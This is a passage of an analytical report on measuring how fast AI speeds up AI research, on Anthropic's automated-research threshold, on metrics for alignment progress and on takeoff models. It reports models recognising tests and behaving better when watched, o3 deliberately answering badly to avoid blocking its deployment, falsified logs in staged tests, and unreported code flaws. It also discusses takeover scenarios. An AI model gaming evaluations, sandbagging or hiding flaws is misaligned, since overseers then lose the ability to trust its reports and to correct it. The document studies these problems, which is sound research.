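
Catching up is harder to dismiss as an explanation for one company's acceleration. Suppose the best models from any company gain 14 points a year, and one company starts 8 points behind. If it draws level within a year, it gains 22 points, or 1.6 times as much as the leaders, even though the leaders have not sped up. Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of acceleration stops when the company reaches the front, because it has nobody left to copy. If the company kept improving that fast afterwards,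 that would be better evidence that AI research itself had sped up.

Data from the rest of the industry provide only a partial check. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen about 1.2 times as fast since August 2025 as Epoch AI's has since late 2024, but the two scales may not be fully comparable. Public indices also leave out internal models, so they may show a recent change late. METR's finding applies to one company, and nobody has published an assessment with similar access for OpenAI or Google. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since published another proposed measure, the perplexity over time of its base models, which have had no post-training. This measure depends less on which benchmarks are popular, but it does not capture what models learn in that later training.

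Growth in inputs other than training compute could also have contributed. Anthropic may have hired faster, bought more data or set aside more chips for experiments. The extra chips would be easy to overlook, because experiments don't add to the size of the final training run. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling experiment compute would make software research 1.37 times as fast and overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. METR, which had data on headcounts and other inputs, estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, leaving about a fifth for all other explanations combined. But it says it might have underrated non-AI causes of research progress.

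Reinforcement learning could temporarily accelerate AI progress without any change in the growth of total compute. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold in a year, and the share it spends on reinforcement learning rises from 2% to 20%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold. Once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double again, after which compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January data, relies on this argument. It estimates that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will account for a large share of compute spending.

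The slowdown had not appeared in AECI by October 2026, and METR found no sign of limits in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. METR was not confident in this finding because its picture of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. A slowdown in 2027 would suggest that at least part of the acceleration came from methods that Anthropic had scaled up from a low base.

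### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its own findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR could still publish its overall conclusions and the AECI trend. But Cotra notes that its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI were removed, so readers see the result of METR's second step but little of the argument for it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also cut the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which METR had seen, are missing too. Other experts therefore can't test whether the records of algorithmic efficiency support the 80% figure, or whether the same data fit a different explanation. METR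 admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, that its staff disagreed about it, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons. He wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

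His argument is strong for evidence that would reveal which methods worked, but less convincing for totals such as the growth in research staff, though competitors can learn where to look even from a total. Anthropic also decided by itself what to withhold, in the month when it planned to sell shares to the public. METR had less at stake. Chan and Huamani report that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone outside the company and METR read the full text without giving it to competitors.

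### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold for automated research depends partly on how much progress has accelerated. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers, which it says they are not close to doing, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a doubling means that Anthropic makes two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic notes that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity.

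Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without them. Its threshold also requires that progress seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. The threshold applies once Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling, so it can apply before a doubling appears in the company's data.

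The two baselines can give different answers. Cotra's paraphrase mentions only the second, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. By that standard, METR's estimate of about 2 puts Anthropic roughly at the threshold. The first baseline could mean the pace Anthropic would have today if its researchers had no AI. With METR's figure of 80%, that pace is 1.2 times the old rate, and AI has raised it to 2 times the old rate, a factor of only 1.7. On this strict reading, the overall acceleration would have to reach about 2.7 before AI had doubled the pace. If Anthropic instead forms its expectation by extending the older trend, the two baselines nearly coincide.

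Over the course of 2026, the company's documents moved steadily closer to the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk report | Catastrophic risk from automated research is very low |
| April | Report on Mythos Preview | AI has not come close to doubling the pace |
| August | Risk report | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Opus 5.5 | Acceleration of at least 1.5 |
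| By early November | System card for Haiku 5.5 | Acceleration of 1.7 |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. But METR agreed partly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It criticised a small staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Its more important objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation.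 AI could speed up research dangerously long before it replaced every researcher, and the twofold test is meant to detect that case.

In the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR reviewed the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version imply an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

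No benchmark can show whether the true value was 1.97 or 2.03. METR's later interval for AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the evidence is consistent with an acceleration well below the threshold or well above it. The decision therefore depends on which mistake Anthropic would rather make. It could declare the threshold met too early and spend money on precautions before it needs them, or wait for proof and perhaps take them only after the research they were meant to protect against has finished.

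Cotra, writing on 6 November, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Three days later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the new model did not cross it. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, which is close in ability to Model 4, the model he links to METR's estimate. He thinks Anthropic had no basis for confidence that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the threshold. A partial answer is that the early version of Model 3 that Anthropic gave METR to test was stronger at AI research than the version it released. But this difference between two versions of one model has little bearing on how fast the company as a whole is progressing.

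The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. He also defends the use of expectations, because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them and Anthropic had acknowledged on 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a determination based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check than one based on scores, and the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

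Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. It plans to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, regular assessments of whether its models pursue the intended goals, and risk reports with outside review. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

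McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress within weeks, including where it stands against the policy. Anthropic also said in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it would publish more on acceleration soon. Such an analysis could narrow the dispute without revealing any methods if it gave two rates of progress on the same index: the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and the rate it believes it would have today without AI.

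## Alignment progress

The danger of faster AI research depends partly on whether alignment progress, meaning progress in making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, speeds up as much as capability progress. Suppose that at today's pace, AI strong enough to take over is six years away and alignment methods good enough for it are four years away. If AI triples the pace of both kinds of research, people have less time to react, but the methods still arrive first. If AI triples the pace of capability research but speeds up alignment research only 1.5-fold, the dangerous AI arrives in two years and the methods eight months later.

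### Where forecasts and plans use it

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a fictional company that automates its research and then finds signs that its newest model is misaligned. In one ending, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company goes back to a model whose reasoning people can read, and its researchers solve enough of the alignment problem to keep control. The forecasting models of Davidson and the AI Futures Project have no term for alignment, so the scenario's writers had to use their judgement to decide how quickly alignment would improve.

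AI companies hope to keep up by automating alignment research as well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts by asking whether models that already help build their successors can give alignment researchers the same kind of boost. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and three co-authors describe such a plan, in which each AI agent works with human researchers to align the next, stronger one. At each step, somebody has to judge whether the research is sound before relying on the new agent. The plan therefore needs a way to recognise alignment progress, even if nobody quantifies it.

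### Why it is harder to define than effective compute

Measuring a gain in compute efficiency requires comparing two equally capable models. An equivalent measure for alignment would require comparing two equally well-aligned models, but there is no agreed task for establishing that they are. One model may flatter its users less than another but take more reckless actions when it runs into an obstacle.

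Differences in ability also make alignment harder to measure. A model might pass a test for sabotage only because it is too weak to sabotage anything. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu and four co-authors note that one may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

The total amount of alignment needed is unknown too. Davidson's guess of four orders of magnitude for the effective FLOP gap is very uncertain, but it has a unit, which alignment lacks. Researchers who have fixed nine of ten known alignment failures could be nearly finished, or they could have fixed only the easy problems, with harder ones still unidentified.

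Success on weak systems may not carry over to stronger ones. A training method that makes a small model honest has not been tested on a model that can deceive its overseers without getting caught. Stronger models may also need to be better aligned, because they can do more damage when they misbehave and because developers give them more tasks. For example, a model that takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks will do so about 100 times in a million tasks. A successor that does so one-fifth as often but is given 20 million tasks will do so about 400 times.

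*Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic similarly called the model the best-aligned it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) The model therefore counts as progress if alignment is measured by behaviour per task, but as a step backwards if it is measured by total risk.

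### Researchers, money and compute

Inputs are the easiest to count, such as the number of alignment researchers, their budgets and their chips. Forecasters have measured how capability rises with compute, but nobody has measured how alignment improves with inputs, so the effect of doubling the budget is unknown.

It is also unclear which work to count. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often label research as safety research because a safety team or well-known safety researcher produced it, or because the label helps with a grant application. Some of that work mainly makes models more capable.

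Spending will become a worse guide to alignment progress as AI does more of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour and ran AI agents on the same problems for about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips for experiments. At those prices, five agents working for two days cost about $960, while one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. A company could therefore cut its alignment budget and still get more done.

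### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Benchmarks measure results instead, but a model may score higher on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues tested for this in 2024, using the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They gave every benchmark the same average and spread, then calculated the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means they are in reverse order.

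| Benchmark | A higher score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
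| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's opinion less | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table follow capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied do the same. A company can raise its scores on these safety benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

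The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject of the test. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On the same questions, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean squared calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score contains the calibration error plus a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

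These correlations don't show why capability and safety scores rise together. Companies that can afford larger models may also spend more on safety training, which would produce a high correlation even if size did nothing for safety. The sample was also small, with only 26 models. Ren and colleagues used 40% as their limit for a "low" correlation, but if one treats the models as a random sample, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%.

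A follow-up covers newer models and AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, the model reads records of what agents did and marks them as safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

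2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The model that ranked as safest also varied by benchmark. Of the 18 models with results on three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

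The relationship between capability and safety varied with the type of failure and the models included. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. Among 40 models the correlation was −0.16, but the difference could be due to chance. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but not among 18.

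These results make it hard to build an index of alignment like the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on capability benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, so a single number per model captures much of the variation. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.22 between safety scores and no common factor behind them, though their sample of 18 models was too small to rule one out. Without a common factor, an overall safety score would depend mostly on the weights its designers chose.

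### When a model recognises the test

Developers also report in system cards how often a model misbehaves in staged situations. For example, testers may give an agent the chance to falsify a log and count how often it does. These rates are closer to what people mean by alignment than scores on an ethics quiz are, but they are useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises as tests. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

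a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8.2%. If a later version recognises 80%, the measured rate is 2.8%. A system card would show misbehaviour falling by two thirds, although the model would behave just as badly in real use.

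In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 recognised alignment tests much more often after a stage of reinforcement learning aimed purely at capabilities. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which the model stated that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during that stage. None of the training tasks were alignment tests. OpenAI suggests that working out how a task will be graded helps a model earn reward, so training may unintentionally encourage models to do it.

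Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) cite a higher, more recent figure in *EvalDetectBench*, a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also measured how well models recognise tests, whether or not the models mention it unprompted. They showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.89, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

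Models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested led to less. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals linked to recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, according to the system card as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with Anthropic that recognition wasn't distorting the results much, but added the qualifier "yet".

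Testers could try to correct the rate by leaving out every test that the model recognised, but a model's output doesn't always show that it recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness*, another outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found unspoken suspicion of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic itself reports that the later Mythos 5 recognises tests at significant rates and does not always put this into words.

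The results of alignment tests can be hard to interpret. In an OpenAI scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, o3 misbehaved 95.2% of the time late in its capability training and 0.7% of the time in the released version. Over the same period, the share of runs in which it reasoned about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to stop writing such reasoning down.

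Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In another scenario, o3 learned that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment. Between the same two stages, reasoning about grading and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misbehaviour (deliberately answering badly) rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Since the measured rate can be too high or too low, testers can't safely treat it as a lower or upper limit.

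### Automated alignment researchers

The August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner is the most direct attempt so far to measure how much alignment research AI can do. The Anthropic study covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model of two to seven billion parameters and three to five benchmarks. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sharing their results.

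On each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to perfection that a method covered:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scores zero if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved. It also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions.

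The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap according to Anthropic's summary. The top methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the failures in nearly all comparisons run with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations to provoke misbehaviour in a model. Improvements from training against one benchmark alone did not carry over, which suggests that alignment should not be measured with any single test.

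For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human proposals.

That last comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The 20% is the average of six people's methods, while the 85% comes from the best of more than 150 attempts in each run. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal at roughly 65% to 70%. People had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, which matters a great deal when failure on one benchmark means a score of zero. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on capabilities. Chen, Wen and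 Kirchner don't treat the 20% and 85% as directly comparable, and they note that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result.

The study does show that AI can now do much of the trial and error needed to reduce a failure that people have already defined and can score. It is weaker evidence that AI can find new approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but in the revision the researchers dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

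"Share of the gap closed" measures progress on a particular benchmark, and 100% is only the top score on that benchmark. A model that reaches it may still have the failure, but the benchmark can no longer measure any improvement. The shares for different failures can't be added into a single measure of alignment progress, because closing half of the gap on social bias and half of the gap on power seeking may reduce the danger by different amounts.

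The test closest to the plan of using one AI to align the next had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had optimized for Petri scores, and the final comparison also used Petri. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

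### Falling failure rates and problems without a test

Anthropic is the clearest proponent of the view that measured failures are falling and that this is real progress. In September 2025 it described Sonnet 4.5 as its most aligned frontier model yet. In 2026 it reported that Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, took far fewer reckless actions, and was much less likely to leave flaws in code unreported. It reported a similar improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Anthropic called the August study an early sign that automated alignment training "could become practical in the near term."

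These failures do real harm, so reducing them would be worthwhile even if AI never became more capable. They also matter for the plan to automate alignment research, because an agent that hides flaws in its code can't be trusted to check its successor. Researchers can also work quickly on failures they can score.

However, models can recognise tests, which weakens much of this evidence. The system card that reports Sonnet 5's better behaviour also reports that it stated significantly more often than earlier models did that it was in a test. The trend isn't steady either. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on Anthropic's assessment of behaviour.

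Other researchers think no test yet exists for the problems that will decide the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can only practise on AI that is too weak to take over, but their methods have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough. On this view, better scores on today's models give little evidence that the methods will work on that stronger AI.

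Bowkis and colleagues make a narrower argument that doesn't require the AI to be hostile. Much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to check, such as deciding whether a collection of evidence shows that a model is safe. Agents could make systematic errors in such work that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave developers confident in a misaligned model. If each of ten successive steps independently had a 95% chance of being free of such an error, the chance that all ten were would be only about 60%. The August study avoided hard-to-check tasks by design and measured success with benchmarks, so its results neither support nor refute the argument.

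In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz argues that risk will by default keep rising until something goes wrong, and that years without a disaster are only modest evidence against this. A simple calculation supports the second point. Five years without a disaster would have a probability of 90% if the annual risk were 2%, and 59% if it were 10%, so they would favour the lower risk by a factor of only about 1.5. Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic's assessment that the risk from Opus 4.8 is very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

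The two sides disagree more about whether future models will fail in the same ways as current ones than about the data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive.

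One of their proposals, which bears directly on the disagreement, is to train a model to forecast the failures of each new generation of AI from what researchers knew about the previous one, and to check its forecasts against past generations. If the forecasts were consistently accurate, researchers would have evidence that lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Frequent errors would suggest that falling failure rates on known tests are a poor guide to the next model. Even a good record would cover only the capability gains that developers had already made.

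## How imprecise quantities change takeoff forecasts

If AI takes over AI research while the number of chips stays fixed, progress could keep speeding up or it could fade. In the simplest models, the outcome depends on one number, which forecasters estimate from the growth of software efficiency and research effort. The plausible values range from ones that would make progress fade to ones that would make it keep speeding up.

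### A simple model of self-improvement

Let A be software efficiency, and let R be research effort, which combines researchers with the compute they use for experiments. Economists have long used equations of the following kind for technology in general:

increase in A per year = c × A^(1−b) × R^l

Here c is a constant. The exponent l is usually below 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b expresses how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

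growth rate of A = c × R^l / A^b

If this rate stays constant for years, R^l must be growing as fast as A^b. Then l times the growth rate of R equals b times the growth rate of A, and

r = l/b = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

So forecasters can estimate r from two growth rates without knowing l or b.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(l−b). If r is above 1, l is larger than b and each improvement takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, each takes longer. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names, "foom" and "fizzle", for these two outcomes.

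Each doubling of A takes 2^(l × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Suppose research effort has been growing fourfold a year, l is 1, and the first doubling after AI takes over lasts three months. A growth rate in these equations is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so if software has been improving threefold a year, r is ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79.

| Measured software progress per year | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
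|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.79 | 1.20 | 6.5 years |
| 4× | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 6× | 1.29 | 0.85 | 1.4 years |
| 10× | 1.66 | 0.76 | 1 year |

Threefold and tenfold are both published estimates of past software progress, so the uncertainty in that one measurement is enough to change the forecast from fading to explosive growth. In the last row, A reaches infinity under the equation after about twelve and a half months. No real software can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then.

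The dividing line matters less if l is small. With an l of 0.3, ten doublings take 3.2 years in the first row and 1.8 years in the last. The sign of the effect depends on r, but its size also depends on l, which is even harder to estimate because it can't be calculated from the two growth rates.

The growth of effort is uncertain too. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If software efficiency triples each year, r is 1.6 when effort doubles each year and 0.92 when it grows as fast as the chip stock. The right growth rate for effort is an average of the rates for staff and chips, weighted by the share of spending that goes to each, but companies don't publish those shares.

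r does not have to stay constant either. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to one process and half to another, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process a hundred times as efficient cuts the total compute needed by slightly less than half. Progress could speed up sharply while AI improves the second process, then stall because the first still needs as much compute as before.

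### Gains that needed more chips

The model describes progress on a fixed stock of chips, but researchers made all past progress while their stock was growing. This inflates r if some software improvements save more compute in larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues as yearly gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With effort growing fourfold a year, these gains give r values of 0.29 and 0.66. The larger value partly reflects growth in compute, which would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. The smaller value may be too low because researchers had little reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

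If R includes the compute used for experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double R. A forecaster who measured r while both researchers and compute were growing must therefore multiply it by labour's share of research effort, α, to get r for a fixed stock of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites estimates for OpenAI of about 0.95 for r and 0.67 for α. Multiplying them gives about 0.64, so r falls from close to the dividing line to well below it.

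The OpenAI estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they also present estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with a substantial part of the probability above 1 in all three fields. But they consider the data weak and the standard equation probably wrong, and argue that targeted experiments would help more than further analysis of old data. For instance, a company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, though using AI agents instead of human teams would make it cheaper.

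### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that r may be high enough for progress to accelerate after AI automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden built on that work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with Epoch AI's estimate of r for computer vision, the field with the best data, and adjusted it five times.

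| Consideration | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves models further | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find before AI takes over | 1.2 |

The first adjustment changes the unit. Davidson and Houlden measure software by how many copies of an AI researcher a company can run, or the equivalent in more capable copies. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a better model on the same chips, so Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many doublings in the number of copies that improvement equals. The estimates were 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and they chose 2. Without this adjustment,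 the final value would be 0.6.

For the last step, they assumed that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits, which they put about ten orders of magnitude away. Starting from an r of 1.7, each order of magnitude lowers r by 0.17. They expected roughly three orders of magnitude by 2030, which would bring r to about 1.2. A forecaster who expected tenfold software progress every year would expect five by then and get 0.85, unless the faster progress also justified raising the starting estimate.

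Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for r, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate follows directly from this range. If they had centred a range of the same logarithmic width on 0.6, the chance would have been 27%.

Their simulation also draws values for two other quantities. The first is the initial speed-up in software progress when AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. They put this between twofold and 32-fold, with a median of eightfold. The second is how far software can improve before reaching its limits, which they put at six to 16 orders of magnitude. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more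 than ten years' worth would. Even with r below 1, a large initial speed-up could produce several years of progress before the pace dropped back.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says its exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that this warning is too weak, and worries that readers will take the formal presentation as evidence that the estimates constrain the forecast. The five adjustments support this objection because each is reasonable and several are large enough on their own to move r across 1.

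### A threshold in index points

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with eight other economists, doesn't assume that better software is worth a certain number of extra copies. It splits the feedback loop into three parts. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of software efficiency) > 1

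The return to research, r, equals ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, when software efficiency and effort both grow threefold a year. The economists use the slope between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index for the last part, which is about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in compute. The middle part must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

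The economists have almost no evidence on the middle part of the loop, how much better models raise researchers' productivity, so they offer a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as its staff reported in the spring, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. The economists conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

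The conclusion changes with other published inputs:

| Change to the calculation | Threshold per point | Observed gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Software progress of 10× a year instead of 3× | 7% | 9% |
| Slope between compute and capability a quarter lower | 20% | 9% |
| Labour given an exponent of 0.55 in research effort | 15% | 5% |

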